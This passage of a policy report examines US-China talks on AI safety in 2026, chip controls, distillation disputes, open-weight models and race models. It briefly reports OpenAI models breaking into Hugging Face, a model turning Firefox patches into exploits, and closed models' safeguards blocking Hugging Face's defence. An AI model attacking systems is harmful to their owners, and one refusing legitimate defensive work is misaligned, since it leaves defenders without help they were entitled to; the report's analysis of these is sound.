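|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

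The two names should cover the same systems, since "SI" is only the official American term for AI. But a Chinese official who knows the older meaning of "super intelligence" might reasonably think that an "SI incident" must involve an exceptionally powerful model. An American official could later use that reading to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure of an ordinary model. The United States had no legal definition of SI yet, and the Chinese officials did not define AI either.

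A more practical problem is that the American and Chinese texts give different dates. An October meeting of officials would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. A mid-November meeting would have fit the Chinese text, but it would have fit the American text only if "by November" includes November itself.

News agencies also disagreed about what the promised exchange would be. The Korea Times, using a report from the South Korean agency Yonhap, took the White House to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, wrote for the Associated Press that the two sides had scheduled a dialogue specifically on AI. On Wu's account, the presidents' meeting would not be enough, and officials would have to hold a separate session.

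Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted New York as the first. Neither named the officials who would take part, said how often they would meet or listed the risks they would discuss. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. In New York, Bessent had spoken of incidents related to national security, but neither text includes that condition. The channel may therefore be broader than he first proposed, or the negotiators may have left the question for later.

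It could also be unclear which of two arrangements covers a military incident involving AI. The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but does not connect it with the AI channel. If an AI-guided drone crossed a border by mistake, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

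AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese text, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The order may not be significant, but the fifth point, on trade, ends with the two presidents giving instructions to carry out what their teams agreed, while the point on AI does not.

On 28 September, China called its dialogue with the United States an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In October, experts met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and suggested ways to make the dialogue work, as China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

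### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel.

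Testing before release was a significant addition because neither September text mentions it. The G20 finance ministers, chaired by Bessent, had left the release of models out of their Asheville statement. Ten weeks later, he proposed discussing the subject with China.

But Bessent promised only an exchange of practices. Each government could describe the tests its developers already run without requiring any developer to run one. China had not said publicly that it expected to discuss testing, so the only public evidence for the plan was Bessent's statement.

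AI took up a small part of the speech. Bessent also discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, soybean and coal purchases, and market access for companies, according to the Treasury text summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Sedensky's report on the same evening, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), does not mention AI.

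### Four accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November during the APEC summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They also had trade, farm purchases, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so they cannot have covered AI in much detail.

Trump's account is the vaguest. He said that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the same report, the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That would be a notable change for Trump, who eight weeks earlier had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. But BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its report does not list any of the guardrails.

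Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this very important and ranked it among the main achievements of the trip. He also said in the interview that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

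These are three different commitments. Suppose a general orders an air campaign and lets an AI system choose every target. He has kept the third commitment, because a human launched the operation, but broken the first, because no human takes part in choosing targets. Whether he has broken the second depends on whether each strike counts as a "major" action.

"Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence before approving a strike, or one who has ten seconds to cancel it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

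In China's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to work together against the security risks of AI and to keep it "always under human control". This comes at the end of a long list, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud. The readout presents it as Xi's own proposal, not as something Trump accepted, and has no passage on military decisions or guardrails.

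According to the same readout, Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". The Chinese officials thus kept Trump's term for AI when reporting his remarks, though they used their own when reporting Xi's. They recorded one agreement between the presidents that could lead to something on AI, which was to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

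The military agreement seems not to have been written down. The White House published *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026) on 20 November, the day of Bessent's interview, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

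Bessent may have been describing something the presidents agreed on in conversation and China chose not to publish. Or he may have turned a general remark by Xi about human control into a promise about warfare. The public evidence does not settle the question. The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons is narrower, but both governments published it, so each can hold the other to its wording, which neither can do with a television interview.

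### No sign of the November session

There is no public record of the exchange on AI that both governments had promised for around November. China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention such an exchange, and neither government is known to have announced a date, a list of participants or a result.

The trade talks are better documented than the AI talks. Ng reports that on 19 November the Chinese commerce ministry said the Board of Trade had first met on 13 November, by video, and that its agriculture working group would meet soon. The ministry had publicised the AI talks in New York, so it would probably have mentioned another round of them if it considered one to have taken place.

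Officials may still have met in private. The White House could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, which the phrase "by November" would allow. The New York session of the dialogue is the only one known so far, and officials held it before the presidents formally announced the dialogue.

### Why AI went to the economic negotiators

Bessent and He Lifeng were already in regular contact over the 2025 truce, and both had direct access to their presidents. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, and He Lifeng attended the meeting there with Xi. When the presidents wanted to discuss AI, they could add it to an existing negotiation. The 2024 Geneva talks had no such negotiation to support them.

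The US Treasury also had its own reasons to care about frontier models. It had spent the spring helping banks repair the software flaws that Mythos exposed, and Bessent expected sudden, "step function" gains in ability from Google's and OpenAI's models too. He could explain this problem to a Chinese counterpart without any theory of how AI might escape human control, because Chinese banks and telecoms companies also have to repair flawed software.

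Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the Board of Investment, which Bessent was to chair, gives the Treasury more influence over where Chinese companies may invest in the United States and which technologies count as sensitive. In his view, the Treasury puts national security first but is less quick to dismiss the benefits of Chinese investment than other American agencies are. Beijing therefore has reasons unrelated to AI to stay on good terms with Bessent.

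### What safety gains from the economic channel

Economic negotiators meet often. Greer and He had a video call in early November, the Board of Trade met about a week later, and the presidents met the week after that. Each meeting gives a sponsor of AI safety another chance to raise a proposal without having to persuade anyone to hold a special conference.

In September, the two governments agreed to extend their trade truce by two months, until 10 January 2027. Their officials have to talk before that date whether or not they want to discuss AI, and adding AI safety to the agenda of a meeting that is already happening takes little extra effort.

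The two sides could also trade concessions. For example, China might agree to name a contact for the incident channel if the United States moved faster on a tariff cut that Chinese exporters wanted. A science ministry could not make such an exchange because it does not control tariffs.

Bessent can offer China dialogue on AI, but he has little control over the concession China values most, access to advanced AI chips. He said in May that the Commerce Department decides on export licences for them, as Lawder reports. On Monday 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent had earlier voiced differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions, but he played them down after the summit.

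### What safety risks there

Either government could withhold cooperation on AI to win concessions in the trade talks. In his November call with He, Greer pressed China to carry out its commitments on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, and the Chinese side complained about American trade restrictions. An official in Greer's position might be tempted to postpone a session on AI until China buys the soybeans it promised to buy. But the delay would put little pressure on the other side, because it would not cause a shortage the way a delayed shipment of magnets would, and the session might never happen.

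Neither government is known to have used AI safety in this way. Xi still called for coordination on AI three days after the new chip restrictions, which suggests that Beijing did not want to stop discussing AI because of them. But some doubt remains, because neither side has explained the missing November session and the chip restrictions came in the same month.

The collapse of the truce would be a greater danger. If the tariffs returned in January, Bessent and He would probably spend their meetings on the emergency or stop meeting. An incident channel would be most useful then, so governments should assign it to officials who would stay in contact even if the trade talks broke down.

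The talks also seem short of people who understand the technology. Chinese state media named only three participants in New York, Bessent, Greer and He, all of whom are economic officials. China's readout from Shenzhen lists four of the Chinese officials present: the head of the Communist Party's central office, the foreign minister, the vice premier and the party secretary of Guangdong province. Specialists may also have attended, but neither government has said so.

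Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models before release needs technical specialists far more than a promise to keep talking does. If nobody present has ever run a test, the two delegations could easily agree on "best practices" without being able to judge them. The American specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bessent would have to borrow them from the Commerce Department, which runs the center and also restricts chip exports to China.

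One possible solution is to follow the Board of Trade, which set up a working group on agriculture so that specialists could deal with barriers to farm trade. A sponsor could ask Bessent and He for a similar group of AI model testers, who would meet between summits and report to the two officials. The testers would have the expertise to make the comparisons, and the officials would keep raising the subject with the presidents.

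### Progress or empty promises

Analysts who see progress tend to value the meetings more than the texts. Wu found no major breakthroughs in Washington but reports that some experts thought the steps important because working groups could stop problems from escalating. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* gives the same assessment. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued after the Beijing meeting that Mythos had shown the need for a real dialogue on frontier AI. He suggested that the United States at least consider helping China use such models for defence, so that a country of its size is not left out of shared efforts to protect vital infrastructure.

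George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He said both sides might want to start with something relatively easy because early results can build trust. This would explain why the Board of Trade met in November while the AI dialogue apparently did not. The same approach could delay talks on AI for a long time, since the two sides will always have easier subjects to discuss.

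The sceptics point to how little the two governments have committed to in writing. Stan complained in September that the presidents had already discussed guardrails in May and signed nothing. The Washington texts partly addressed this a week later, with two commitments that both governments published. Shenzhen produced nothing comparable, and only one side made the boldest claims there.

Other analysts doubt that the wider relationship will hold. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports warnings that the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could all test it. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and he needed to satisfy farmers.

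The optimists have the stronger argument about September. Between May and September, the two governments moved from talks with no signed agreement to agreeing on a dialogue and a channel, which is more than they had managed since 2024. On Shenzhen, the sceptics are more convincing. After September, the Americans described larger ambitions on testing and military decisions, but the deadline for the only dated promise passed with no public sign that anyone had kept it.

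Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to complete the tariff cuts there and decide what happens to the truce, so AI may again get only a few minutes. A sponsor could use those minutes to ask both governments to set a date for the next session of the dialogue and publish it in the same words.

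## How competition over AI models obstructs safety talks

American and Chinese officials discuss AI safety while their governments compete to have the best AI. Three disputes keep coming up around the talks: American controls on advanced chips, Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American models, and models that anyone can download. There is also a wider suspicion that the other side talks about safety to slow its rival down, though this is better documented in Beijing than in Washington.

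### Chip controls

Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and the best come from American companies such as Nvidia. The United States restricts which of these chips China can buy. In May 2026 it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Stan reports that each company could buy up to 75,000, but that very few had arrived by July and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Beijing may have wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Yet Roytburg reports that looser American controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington that month.

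Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close that route. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large volumes of computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China. Exporters also need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will divert them to China.

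The rule has gaps. It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States.

The timing of the rule, just before the summit, looked deliberate, and Reuters observes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. But the Commerce Department was also under pressure at home. Journalists had reported that it ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and a scandal had just drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large buyer of those chips. The department might have issued the rule that week even without a summit.

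The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In May Bessent had described chip licences as a matter for Commerce, but six months later his department helped draft the new limits while he led the talks on AI safety. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the Treasury's offer to share safety practices had the same purpose as its chip rule.

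China's foreign ministry said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington imposes no new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals.

The controls limit what the talks can cover, though they did not stop the presidents from discussing AI in Shenzhen. Many proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement would have each country declare its computing power. But a Chinese company that disclosed its computing power would also show American officials which supply to cut off next.

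### Accusations of copying

AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) defines distillation as training an AI model to mimic the output of a larger, more capable one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can save a lot of research and computing power, so successful distillation also makes chip controls less effective.

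Before both of the year's state visits, American officials accused Chinese groups of copying American AI. Ahead of the Beijing summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reports that on 8 September, two weeks before Xi came to Washington, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies argued that distillation narrows the American lead and could improve China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

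China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also complain that the American agencies gave no evidence and had themselves accepted distillation as a legitimate research method.

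The charge of a double standard has some basis. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. However, using a model that its developer gave away is different from extracting answers from a model whose developer is trying to prevent this.

Stronger evidence for the American complaint appeared in November, when Reuters published *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that Chinese entities were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries.

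It is less clear how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argues that copying can help a company catch up but cannot put it in the lead. He cites Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October after American developers had strengthened their defences. The release is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers can only copy, but it does not show that copying played no part, because Moonshot could have continued to use answers it collected earlier, if it had any.

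The dispute makes developers more reluctant to share information that safety talks depend on. Bessent wants the two countries to compare how they test models before release, and a useful comparison would reveal something about what each model can do. American caution has affected even allies. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, a refusal that led some in the British government to fear that companies were going along with American protectionism.

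### Open-weight models

Chinese developers release the weights of their strongest models more readily than American developers do, and they cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or biology with possible harmful uses.

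Software makers sometimes publish the code for a repair before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. A later model in the same series, GLM 5.3, could help them do this. *Open-weight models*, by the American research group Epoch AI, describes how the model turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

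But open weights can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the attempt. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the company then used an open-weight model from China. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li.

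A developer can also take precautions before it publishes a model's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. This is a real safety measure, although users might be able to train some of the ability back in.

The two countries therefore have different interests in any rule about releasing models. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model would suit American companies that sell access to models on their own servers. It would stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights for anyone to download, a practice that has won them users around the world. American officials can point out that a capable model with weak safeguards is available to the terrorists and criminals whom both governments say they want to stop.

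### Suspicion about motives

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the leaders of several rival American companies supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools such a slowdown would need. Stan reports that Beijing called the industry's proposal fearmongering.

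China has an obvious reason to be suspicious of a slowdown, since one that began while American models were ahead could preserve the American lead. Chinese officials had been similarly suspicious of the alarm over Mythos in the spring. When China's commerce ministry answered the copying charge, it accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power.

In Washington, officials worry more that their own safety rules will let China catch up. In May Trump postponed signing an order on AI, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed a safety order that asked companies to share advanced models before release but did not require them to, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

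Trump also opposes international authority over AI. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Roytburg contrasts this with the incident channel that Bessent proposed to China the same week, but the channel would give other countries no say over American companies. A sponsor would do well to avoid wording that suggests a global regulator.

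### How far ahead the United States is

In April 2026 Bessent said American AI was three to six months ahead of China's, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He did not say how he measured the lead. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing the two countries.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tests by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

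| Estimate | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, April 2026 | 3–6 months | American AI against Chinese AI, with no stated test |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight against closed models on a general index |
| AISI, summer 2026 | 4–7 months | Two Chinese open-weight models against closed models on cyber tests |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Open-weight against closed models on cyber tests |
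| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro against closed models on general benchmarks |

A general benchmark combines many skills, so a Chinese model can be close behind overall but further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI published its October estimate shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's hacking ability, so a future cyber test of it could be misleading. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about twice as far as the best Chinese one.

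Public tests may understate the gap, because developers can train models on the test questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. However, Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and three points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

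The United States has a clearer advantage in computing power. Bessent put its share of the world total at between 50 and 60 percent and cited studies projecting 70 or 80 percent within a few years. He also argued that a rival would find it very hard to catch up after a leap like Mythos. A lead of a few months can matter more when models are improving quickly, because it means a larger gap in ability.

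### A two-country game

A simple game shows why two governments that both fear a disaster may still race. Suppose each country can develop AI carefully or fast. The prize for success is worth 10. The countries split it equally if they go at the same speed, but if only one goes fast, it takes everything. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful, 30 percent if one goes fast and 40 percent if both do. A disaster costs each country D. Each country's expected payoff is therefore:

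payoff = share of the prize − chance of disaster × D

The table gives country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| Choices | D = 10 | D = 30 | D = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A fast, B careful | 7, −3 | 1, −9 | −8, −18 |
| A careful, B fast | −3, 7 | −9, 1 | −18, −8 |
| Both fast | 1, 1 | −7, −7 | −19, −19 |

At D = 10, each country does better by going fast, whatever the other does. If B is careful, A gets 7 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and −3 by being careful. Both countries therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A promise to be careful would not hold without some penalty for breaking it.

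At D = 30, each country is careful if it trusts the other to be. If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 1 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets −9 by being careful and −7 by being fast. A should therefore be careful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will be. Talks could do the most good in this case, because they can change what each government expects of the other without changing what it wants.

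At D = 60, being careful is always better. Even if B goes fast, A gets −18 by being careful and −19 by going fast. Neither country needs a treaty to be careful, although it might still want to persuade a rival who underestimates the danger. Going fast is always better when D is below 16.7, and being careful is always better when D is above 50.

The two governments may also disagree about D. Suppose the American president thinks it is 10 and the Chinese president thinks it is 30. The American president goes fast whatever China does. The Chinese president expects this and goes fast too, because −7 is better than −9. One sceptical government is enough to start a race that the other wanted to avoid, so shared evidence about the danger could matter as much as trust.

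Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a more realistic game, in which two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study. When the risk is intermediate, racing and restraint can both be stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

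### What a lead does in a race model

The two countries in the simple game are equally capable, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows one team to be ahead. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project avoids disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

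The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Enmity of 0 means a team doesn't care who succeeds, while enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.15, the chance rises to 85 percent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity falls by half to 0.5, the chance drops to 40 percent, the same as if the lead doubled and enmity stayed at 1.

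Bessent's public statements suggest strong enmity. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (quoted in Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believed this would accept a great deal of danger to avoid losing.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about one another's capabilities can make the teams less safe. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The chance rises to 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This suggests that Washington and Beijing could increase the danger by exchanging details about their best models.

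But in their model each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas governments can respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) relies on each rival seeing at once when the other stops, and their other paper finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer. Openness therefore seems more useful for showing that a rival has kept its promise than for showing exactly how close the race is.

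### What the models leave out

Neither the two-country game nor the Armstrong model includes competition between companies within each country. An American president could sincerely choose to be careful while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still raced for customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such companies. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common limit on the share of computing power each spends on research, they take 69 months. The figures are illustrative, but the difference shows how much can be left out by treating a country as a single player.

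Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising safety controls and audits. The accord includes no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Companies still have some freedom to slow down on their own. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again.

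Gan also finds that complete openness could slow companies to the common pace, because no developer could get ahead if all of them published their findings immediately. Open-weight releases are much less open than this, since they come late and developers keep some research private. An American official would add that published findings also reach China.

The models also leave out other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Few could afford a frontier model today, but a deal between two governments would not bind the rest.

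### Whether American leadership makes talks possible

In June 2026 Bessent told an audience in New York that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". In May he had said he did not think there would be talks if China led. Some evidence supports his view. China took more interest in shared practices after Mythos, and a country that is behind has good reason to ask about dangerous tools it does not yet have.

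The timing supports Bessent's claim less well. The American lead in cyber capabilities was wider through most of 2025 than in mid-2026, by AISI's measure, but the two governments held no talks on AI in 2025. Mythos and the trade truce explain the revival of talks better than the size of the lead does. The claim is also convenient for Bessent, because it makes competition with China look like a way to keep the safety talks going.

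The opposing view is that a narrow lead makes the leader less willing to accept limits. Trump's decision to postpone his order in May is direct evidence for this. The Armstrong model gives the same result. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does too, in examining a possible pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower can borrow less from the leader as it gets closer, so it needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. The leader then has less time to react to cheating, and deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

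These numbers come from assumptions about a future scenario, not from data on the two countries. They suggest that chip controls could make a pause easier for Washington to accept, since the controls slow the follower's own research. They also suggest a six-month lead gives the United States more room to be careful than it might seem. Neither point is likely to persuade Beijing to accept the controls.

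*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played a game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when the other player had just chosen it. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and players in a short game are very different from governments. Still, the result suggests that a bigger American lead could make the United States more careful and China less so.

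Both views of the lead can be partly right, because one explains why China would talk and the other concerns what the United States would concede. Together they fit what happened in 2026, when the two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel but set no limits on their models.

### Opponents, supporters and countries left out

Opponents of a deal believe even a small lead protects the United States. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June that a six-day lead would give Americans six days to find and fix weaknesses in their software, while a six-day Chinese lead would give China time to exploit them. Their case is strongest where cheating is hard to detect. A country that slowed down while its rival secretly continued could lose the prize and still suffer the disaster, as the careful country does in the two-country game.

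*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, questions whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. If so, opponents of a deal are helping to create the Chinese behaviour they fear. But an American president could not predict from this argument what China would do if the United States slowed down first.

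Supporters of a deal can point to agreements between worse enemies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty as perhaps the closest precedent. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear forces and set out detailed ways of checking each other. Such agreements can also be fragile, as Russia showed when it suspended its participation in a successor treaty before it expired. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a smaller start, in which the United States and China would tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. The disputes over chips and copying make both kinds of information especially sensitive.

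Many developing countries fear that a deal between the United States and China would shut them out. Pakistan has warned against using safety to deny countries technology, and recent American measures make the fear understandable. The November chip rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia and Brazil, both G20 members and founding members of China's new AI organisation. Earlier in 2026, the United States also temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Chen and Li.

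For countries that cannot build frontier models, open weights offer access that no foreign government can later withdraw. But these countries also need protection from people who misuse the same models. A proposal that helped them defend themselves, such as through early access to tools that find and repair software flaws, would probably win more support at the G20 than one that only restricted what they could download.

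## Choosing requests a rival can accept and check

Washington and Beijing are more likely to accept a request on AI safety, and to keep their word afterwards, if it passes three tests:

- Shared loss: does each side suffer if the other fails to do what it promised?
- Leakage: can a government keep the promise without revealing how to build stronger models?
- Checking: can each side find out whether the other is complying?

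The strictness of the checks should depend on how much a government could gain by cheating. A government that secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead, so its rival would want firm proof that training had stopped. Weaker checks may be enough for an agreement not to let computers launch nuclear weapons, because a government that secretly broke it would gain little and endanger itself.

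A request that passes the tests is acceptable but may not be important, since some of the easiest promises would change very little. Some of the most valuable promises fail the tests badly.

### What rivals can share without helping each other

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment of leakage in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They warn that working with a rival could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage. They then check four kinds of safety work for these dangers.

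Research on verification is a good candidate for cooperation between rivals, because a check confirms a claim that a country has already made. If a developer declares how much computing power it used to train a model, nobody learns how to train a better model by confirming the figure. But inspectors in a data centre may notice how its owners protect it, and a partner who helps design a checking device could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

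Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also good requests, because officials mostly write down what both sides already know and neither side needs access to the other's models. The political risk is that governments and companies will use the protocols to favour their own industries, as they often do with standards.

Shared infrastructure is harder. Computers bought for safety research can also train stronger models, and jointly written software can contain hidden entry points.

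Evaluations can leak secrets in less obvious ways. To learn the worst a model could do, testers have to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their models. A tester who shares a new elicitation technique may therefore give away an improvement. Tests related to weapons and cyberattacks can leak other secrets, because testing whether a model could damage a power grid requires knowing where the grid is weak. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

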